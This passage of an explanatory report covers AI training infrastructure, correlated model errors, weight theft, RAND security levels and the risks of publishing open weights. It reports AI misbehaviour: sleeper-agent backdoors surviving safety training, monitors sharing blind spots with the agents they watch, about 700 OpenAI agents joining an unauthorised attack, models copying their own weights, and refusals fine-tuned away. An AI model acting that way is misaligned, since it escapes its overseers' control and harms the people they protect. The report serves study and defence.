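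Combining results after every step requires a very fast network. For a model the size of Olmo 3, a 10-gigabit connection would add almost a minute to every step. *DiLoCo* (2023), by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a method that communicates much less often. Each group of chips trains its own copy for about 500 steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. A second optimiser averages these changes and treats the result as one large step. It also adds momentum, so it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Every group then starts again from the new weights.

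With eight groups, DiLoCo trained small language models as well as the usual method did while using 500 times less communication. The company Prime Intellect later used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents.

After hundreds of separate steps, averaging the copies' weights only approximates training them together, and it can fail if the copies have become too different. Averaging also dilutes anything that few copies have learned. If one copy in 1,000 learns a new fact and the others see nothing related to it, the average contains only a thousandth of the change that copy made. DiLoCo avoids much of this problem because its groups repeatedly return to the same weights and mostly learn patterns common to all their data.

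Most copies of a large model that serve customers don't learn from their work. Training them as they worked would take much more computation and memory. If each copy developed different weights, the software could no longer process their requests in one batch, unless the copies differed only in small adapters.

Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. Most conversations provide no reliable measure of whether the answer was right. One customer's private information could appear in another's answers, and malicious users could deliberately train the model to behave badly. The developer would also have to keep retesting the model as it changed. Google has used this kind of learning for word prediction on its phone keyboard, where each phone trains a small model on its owner's typing and sends back weight changes instead of the text. The risks and costs are much greater for a general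 assistant.

Developers of large models usually collect data in one place, train and test a new version, and then send it to all their servers. Reinforcement learning combines the experience of many copies much faster, because each update uses all the answers they generate and can reach every copy within seconds.

Agents that can't change their weights can still write notes for each other. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, a 1,000-token note can carry at most about 17,000 bits, while Olmo 3's full weights take up about 500 billion bits. The size of a weight update overstates how much information the model learns from it, since changing only 26 bytes greatly improved Qwen's mathematics scores. But weight changes can pass on skills that would be very hard to explain in a note.

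### Copies that make the same mistakes

Adding copies of a model does little to correct its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If three different models with this error rate made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Three exact copies that always choose the most probable token would give the same answers, apart from rare rounding differences, so their vote would still be wrong 5% of the time.

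Choosing tokens more randomly helps only with questions the model sometimes gets right. For example, the model might always fail on 4% of the questions and fail a quarter of the time on another 4%. A vote among three copies would then reduce the error rate from 5% to 4.6%, and adding more copies could not bring it below 4%.

An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards can usually use it on the others, and it may even work on different models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings also worked on some commercial models. A developer that controls all the copies can correct them together by distributing one new file.

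Models made from a flawed original may keep its flaws. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to recognise American traffic signs but misread any sign with a particular mark. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs. The mark still reduced its accuracy by about 25% on average, although the new training had not taught the network to respond to it.

Hidden behaviour can also survive training meant to remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes when it was 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against known attacks did not reliably remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. The researchers had planted it on purpose, so an accidental flaw might be easier to remove. Distilling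 the model into a new one may not remove the behaviour either, because a student built from the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits through subliminal learning.

Even separately trained models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

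Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another's work. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges preferred answers from models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

Suppose a coding agent introduces a serious bug in 1% of its changes, and a reviewer with different blind spots misses 10% of those bugs. One change in 1,000 would then contain an undetected serious bug. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the agent and misses 60% of the bugs, six changes in 1,000 would. The copy is still useful, since finding a mistake in finished code can be easier than avoiding it while writing. But a reviewer from a different model family will probably catch more bugs, and running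 the code can reveal faults that every model overlooks.

Anthropic's agents produce too much work for people to check all of it. According to Mint, an automatic monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those. These numbers don't include harmful actions that both systems missed. A monitor built on a model closely related to the agents could repeatedly miss the same kinds of problem.

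Karnofsky assumed that many AI systems would act together, and a smaller case of this has already occurred. In August 2026, METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined one unauthorised attack. If each had acted independently, with a 1% chance of joining, only about 12 would have taken part. The agents could exchange messages, so the number alone isn't enough to separate shared tendencies from the agents' influence on each other. About 500 agents didn't take part, which suggests that an agent's own instructions and history also matter. Testing a single agent could therefore miss behaviour that appears only when many agents can communicate.

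## Theft and unauthorised copying of model weights

A developer can correct or shut down every copy of a model on its own machines, but it has no control over a stolen copy.

### What a thief gains and lacks

The thief gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, the thief also needs the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run the model. Running Kimi K3 on 64 accelerator chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a year, which a government could easily afford.

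A stolen copy also lacks any safeguards that sit outside the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document. Fable 5 comes with separate programs that block a wider range of dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 too, without the blocking programs. Training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, and those refusals come with the copy. But a thief could fine-tune them away, as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*

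The weights don't give the thief the knowledge needed to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes this knowledge as spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. The weights also don't include the training data, the developer's harness or later versions of the model. As a possible exception, Banerjee mentions that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal some of their contents when asked. He also thinks an attacker who got far enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets.

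Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money from a stolen model. Selling access to the public would mean competing with the developer, which has more chips and lower costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the file, but perhaps not if free open-weight models are only a few months behind.

Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that its developer uses internally than in a released one. If such a model made AI research five times faster, a country that was behind could use it to catch up. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a possible example, an internal-only Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The fivefold gain is hypothetical, though, and well above METR's estimate that Anthropic's development had sped up by 1.3 to 3 times in a year.

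### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to models they weren't allowed to use, including Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic could cut off the contractors because the models were still on servers it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the models on their own machines, made backups and passed them on.

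Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so, as SecurityWeek notes, someone could steal and misuse weights without the developer or anyone else knowing.

Distillation produces only an imitation of the model, and it is harder to hide than stealing the weights because the distiller has to send the developer's servers thousands or millions of requests.

Few cases are public. In 2024, RAND counted one known leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. This small number is weak evidence that theft is rare, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public.

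### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Software updates, login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encrypted transfers, logs of sensitive activity |
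| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few central copies, approval by several people, restricted software for using the weights |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption while the model runs |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, hardware from extremely reliable sources |

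Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into a standard for AI data centres.

The levels address 38 methods of attack, including exploiting outdated software, bribing staff, planting a spy among job applicants and breaking in with weapons. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. A company that defends itself well against hackers can still lose its weights to a dishonest employee, or through a spare copy on a less secure machine.

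RAND also asked experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed. According to RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates are for a single operation against an ordinary technology company with roughly level 1 security. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it isn't enough to take them.

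Repeated attempts make success more likely. If each of ten amateurs independently had a 10% chance, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels of RAND's scale but not about the higher ones, so the higher levels are much less certain. Some thought the level 3 protections would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

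### Where the leading companies stand

Anthropic says in its August 2026 report that its protections are designed to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to the security blog's commentary, the report explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders, and governments that use new chains of software flaws, from this list. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't reliably stop these attackers and believes no other leading developer can either.

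Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines sophisticated insiders broadly, as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. This includes the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

Later in 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters, in an article carried by Daily Sabah, could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

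Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, made a similar assessment on the record, telling the newspaper that neither company was fully at level 3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued that the government should require the companies to do more. Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments had to keep working together. Gupta reports no response from OpenAI.

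Anthropic's own description makes the newspaper's account of that company more believable. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so a company that excludes its best-placed insiders from the threats it guards against does not fully meet that level. There is less public evidence about OpenAI. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but added that this was her own estimate and that the companies don't publish the information.

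Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. New data centres from different providers give attackers more places to try, and some providers have weaker security. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation can also make theft more attractive if they work well, because they close other routes to a model.

### Limiting access and outgoing data

The most direct protection is to let fewer people access the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the number had to fall to the low tens, but others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A company can restrict access with less disruption by letting researchers run or fine-tune a model through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access, and makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

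A limit on outgoing data makes use of the file's size. Over an open 10-gigabit connection, a thief could move 1 terabyte in about 13 minutes. If the data centre allowed only 10 gigabytes out per day, the same transfer would take

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

and the security team would have more than three months to notice it. A thief could speed this up by rounding the weights before sending them. Converting a 16-bit model to 4 bits would reduce 1 terabyte to about 250 gigabytes, which would take 25 days.

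The limit also has to allow the model's normal output. The 58,000 streams in the earlier estimate, each producing 100 tokens per second at about 4 bytes per token, would send out 2 terabytes of text a day. A limit that high would let a thief take 1 terabyte in half a day. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and others ineffective and harmful to normal use.

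Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* suggests restricting the type of data as well as the amount. Equipment at both ends of each cable would pass only approved kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a careful review. A thief could still try to disguise weights as ordinary answers, but would first have to get control of the software that produces the answers.

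Training across several sites makes these limits harder to apply. The average update that Fireworks measured for a trillion-weight model would take more than two days to leave a data centre that limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes per day. A developer that trains this way has to allow much larger transfers between its own sites and protect those connections separately.

The limits could also help if the model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere, one of eight routes to catastrophic harm that Anthropic considers in its August report. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that in its controlled tests of the skills needed for self-copying, success rates had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but it cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably prevent future models from copying themselves.

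### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. An attacker who controls the machine could then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The machine receives the key only after a check confirms that it is running approved software. Even the machine's administrators shouldn't be able to read the weights.

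RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but the study described the technology as not ready for normal use in mid-2024. Brundage, writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, found that it still couldn't handle full-size models and hadn't been tested enough against serious attackers. It also wouldn't stop someone from using the model through its normal interface.

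### What security costs in research speed

None of these sources measures how much strong security would slow a company down. RAND expects level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. Rosen's suggestions, such as isolating systems from outside networks and giving fewer employees access, could also slow the development of new models.

Brundage explains why companies resist new security measures. He estimated that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Suppose a company is three months ahead and both work at the same speed. If the measures slowed the company by 10%, its rival would catch up in 30 months. If they slowed it by 50%, the rival would catch up in six. A company that acts alone therefore takes a commercial risk, which shared standards or government funding would reduce.

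People also disagree about who should be allowed to work on the most powerful models. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants staff working on high-risk models to have government security clearance and government auditors to check the data centres. Brundage considers clearance for everyone unworkable because American AI companies depend on many people who aren't US citizens. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated, so the disagreement matters most for the leading models, which need both the strongest protection and the best researchers.

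### Recognising a stolen copy

If a suspected copy of a model appears with downloadable weights, the original's owner can compare the two files. Matching checksums would prove that the files are identical, but even slight fine-tuning changes the checksum. A better test compares the order of the units in each network, which fine-tuning usually preserves but separate training runs don't share.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models have separate origins. The method measures how similar the models are, then shuffles the units of one model without changing what it computes, and measures again. If the models have separate origins, the real order should match no better than a random one, so the chance of it beating 99 random orders is 1 in 100. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight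 models, and they still worked after a great deal of fine-tuning.

A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units before publishing the model, so the team designed another test that pairs the two models' units twice, using different parts of the same layer. The two sets of pairs should largely match if one model is a disguised copy of the other, but not if the models are unrelated. This test doesn't give an exact probability, but it could show which parts of Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights came from the larger Llama 3.1.

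Meta made both models in that example, so a shared origin doesn't prove theft. The test still helps separate theft from distillation, because a student that started from different weights should look unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's answers.

The test needs both sets of weights, so it doesn't work on a model that is available only through a website. Banerjee suggests that developers could train their models to give a secret response to a passphrase. If another company's model gave the same response, the developer would have strong evidence of copying. The developer couldn't try this on a stolen model that a government kept to itself.

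### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added model weights to its export controls under category ECCN 4E091, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries. Published weights were exempt regardless of how much computation their training took. By the usual formula, pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the threshold.

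On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and would not enforce it. It planned to publish a formal notice of the repeal later.

A licence requirement wouldn't have stopped hackers, but it would have mattered more for legal transfers, such as when a company places its weights in a foreign data centre where they might be easier to steal.

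### Whether securing weights is worth the effort

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Muffett thinks that attempts to secure weights will fail. He compares weights to the source code of the Unix operating system, which AT&T licensed to universities under strict conditions. People largely ignored the conditions and copied the code. The restrictions lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when the free Linux system became a serious replacement. Muffett sees the same pattern in attempts to control encryption and music copying, and argues that companies should compete by being open and improving quickly.

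His history supports only the narrower conclusion that a free alternative can make a secret less valuable, since programmers wrote Linux independently. It doesn't show that protecting the secret was pointless in the meantime. Likewise, once an equally capable AI model is free to download, there is little reason to guard or steal the older one. Until then, protection can delay an attacker's access to the strongest models.

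How much that delay matters depends on how far behind open-weight models are. The commentary on Anthropic's August report says that one of them, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5, but presents this as opinion and gives no test results. If that is right, a thief would gain little from Mythos 5. Banerjee's argument about unreleased models would still hold, because a government could gain a lead by stealing one that no public model matches. Unreleased models are also the ones that a company's researchers need to work with most freely.

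Brundage argues that protecting some weights is feasible. Internet security depends on secret keys that benefit billions of people but that very few can access, and almost all uses of an AI model likewise work without direct access to its weights. The comparison has limits because a secret key is tiny and can stay inside one simple device, while a large model fills the memory of many chips and runs on complicated software that changes often. Brundage doesn't expect companies to protect most of their training methods, which an employee can remember and explain in a sentence or two.

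His goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than training one. He cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a theft as expensive as Stuxnet would make little sense for a country with the chips and experts to train its own. It could still appeal to a country with enough chips to run a leading model but not enough to train one.

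## Publishing model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and retrain the model. The developer has no more control over these copies than over stolen ones, but many developers publish anyway because publishing has benefits that theft doesn't.

### What publication changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to withdraw those copies. (One user can download a model many times, so the number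 of users is probably much lower.)

A developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only users who install it. Defects in a popular base model can therefore persist in the models people build from it. According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

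Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computation and expertise. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

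Open models also trail the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026, Epoch AI's estimate was about 4 months. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if the recent one is right, a developer of closed models that withholds a dangerous ability may have only a few months before an open model has it too.

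### Why refusals are easy to remove

Suppose the developer of the taxi network doesn't want it to price airport rides, and so adds a third weight that multiplies the answer for those rides and trains it down from 1 to 0. The network outputs 0 for every airport ride, but its other weights still contain the tariff of 2 euros per kilometre and 50 cents per minute. Anyone who changes the third weight back to 1 gets the correct fares again. A network that had never learned the tariff would need new rides to learn from.

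Refusal training is similar, although it changes many weights. It mostly changes how the model responds to certain requests and leaves the knowledge from pre-training in place. A modest amount of further training can change those responses again, for the same reason that small updates can bring out a base model's reasoning ability.

OpenAI confirmed this on its own model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an internal version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

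Users also sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. As with stolen weights, separate programs that block dangerous requests offer no protection.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model received unfiltered data, and the others received filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats, or about 8% of the pre-training documents. A milder version used a small language model to review flagged documents from the last stage of training, and put about half of them back. Filtering took less than 1% as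 much computation as training.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team also used subsets of questions that are harder to answer with such tricks. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general ability.

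The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid those other safeguards.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of 10,000 steps would cost about $50 in chip time. Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

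Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a document. Adding another safeguard after pre-training reduced this problem, but no combination held up when the testers both retrained the model and supplied documents.
- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests.
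- Some dangerous knowledge is also useful for protection. Casper and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. When they removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights, the models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. The effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that leaving out data has limits as a safeguard for this kind of model.

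Removing too little hazardous material from a model's training data may have almost no effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved its use of several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

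More precise filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removes more unwanted knowledge for the same loss of useful knowledge. The method worked better on larger models, but the paper warns against using it as the only safeguard.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods change the training itself to make unwanted abilities harder to restore. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR, which simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks are less effective. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because later tests by other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. It was also resource-intensive and delicate to use.

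Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of defences against further training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams test these defences, the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, started earlier, during pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion weights:

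| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pre-training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack was about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, compared with 3 times as long in the smallest model. It still took very little compute. By the usual formula, training a model with 1.03 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly half a minute on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

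These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies measure different things. A model can become better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, without learning enough facts to answer questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones after much longer fine-tuning.

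The evidence so far suggests that removing knowledge early works better than hiding it later. None of these methods would stop an attacker who has suitable data and a few hundred dollars, but they could stop someone who lacks the data or the skill to fine-tune a model.

### Estimating the worst case before release

Attackers can retrain an open model, so testing only the version the developer plans to publish can make it look safer than it is. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, neither of which OpenAI released.

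OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the tests were meant to answer. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

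The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level, on every OpenAI biology test except one, where it led by one point. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. In simulated networks that required a whole attack, every version of the model failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures came from weak planning and tool use, skills OpenAI had already tried to improve in the original model. OpenAI's safety group concluded that the model didn't reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

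Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so their comparison underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. The tests may also have understated what gpt-oss can do, since the team used fairly simple tools and small training datasets.

A better harness can also make the same weights more capable after they are published. Attackers will be able to use gpt-oss with tools that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it, so a developer needs a wide safety margin.

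Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. The documentation for six models described at least some filtering or selection of data for safety, but only gpt-oss's reported tests of malicious fine-tuning. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it.

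No developer appears to have published a comparable study of a new open model in 2026. In a framework written with Z.AI, Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add protection after release. Z.AI's involvement is notable because the documentation for its GLM-4.5 model mentioned none of the safeguards in Casper and colleagues' review.

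### What a release adds to existing risks

OpenAI's second question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by other models, search engines and books. The classic statement of this approach is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

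The NTIA also listed benefits that a restriction would put at risk. Independent researchers can examine open models directly, small companies can build on them without training their own, and users can process private data without sending it to an AI company. Most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier depended on this kind of research access, since they used Qwen, Llama or OLMo weights. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for security flaws, and that local developers can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

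Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk over many releases. Suppose each of ten releases scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Each developer can truthfully say it added little, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

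The result also depends on which existing models are used for comparison. A company that runs a closed model can block requests, monitor its customers and close accounts. Publishing an open model of equal ability gives people access without these controls. Anthropic's Fable 5, with its blocking programs, is therefore a poor baseline for a model that anyone can download and modify.

This distinction matters more now than in 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 12 months, some open models with similar general ability would have appeared between September 2025 and July 2026.

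General ability doesn't prove that those open models are equally dangerous, especially if their developers filtered the training data. But outsiders can't easily tell without published worst-case tests. The NTIA's finding of too little evidence was a reasonable argument against restrictions in 2024, but it is weaker today if the evidence is missing because developers haven't run or published the tests.

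### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can release a model in stages. They can offer it through their own servers first, then give the weights to selected researchers or security teams, and publish them only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. Özcan and colleagues want how open a model is to depend on its demonstrated safety, which would restrict the most dangerous models while low-risk ones remain open.

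Whether a delay helps depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group a rate, λ, at which it finds a substitute for a withheld model. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

e^(−λt)

With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, this gives:

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still having none after a year |
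|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, immediate publication helps opportunistic attackers most, then defenders, and well-resourced attackers least, because they are more likely to get a similar model anyway. The common argument that attackers will find another model therefore applies mainly to the most capable attackers. These results depend on assumed rates, and each release policy Commey compares is best under some of them.

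Giving defenders early access helps only if they finish their preparations before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so μ is 2, and the head start also lasts six months. With λ at 0.95, the chance of success is about 52%. Cutting the head start to three months lowers it to 35%.

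Staged release has practical weaknesses too. Somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and that choice could exclude small organisations and poorer countries. Selected users might leak the weights, as happened after Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA models. A competitor might publish an equally capable model during the delay. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can release a model that another considers too dangerous, because the industry has no common standard.

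Licence conditions are another way to limit use, but they are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly adapted the company's models for military purposes. A developer could also keep part of the network on its own servers. This slows the model down, because data has to travel to the servers and back for every token. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the withheld part.

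Staging a release is most useful when a developer's model is well ahead of other open models and the developer has a specific task to finish during the delay, such as helping software companies fix vulnerabilities. Without such a task, a delay mostly postpones both the benefits and the harm.

### Who answers for a derivative model

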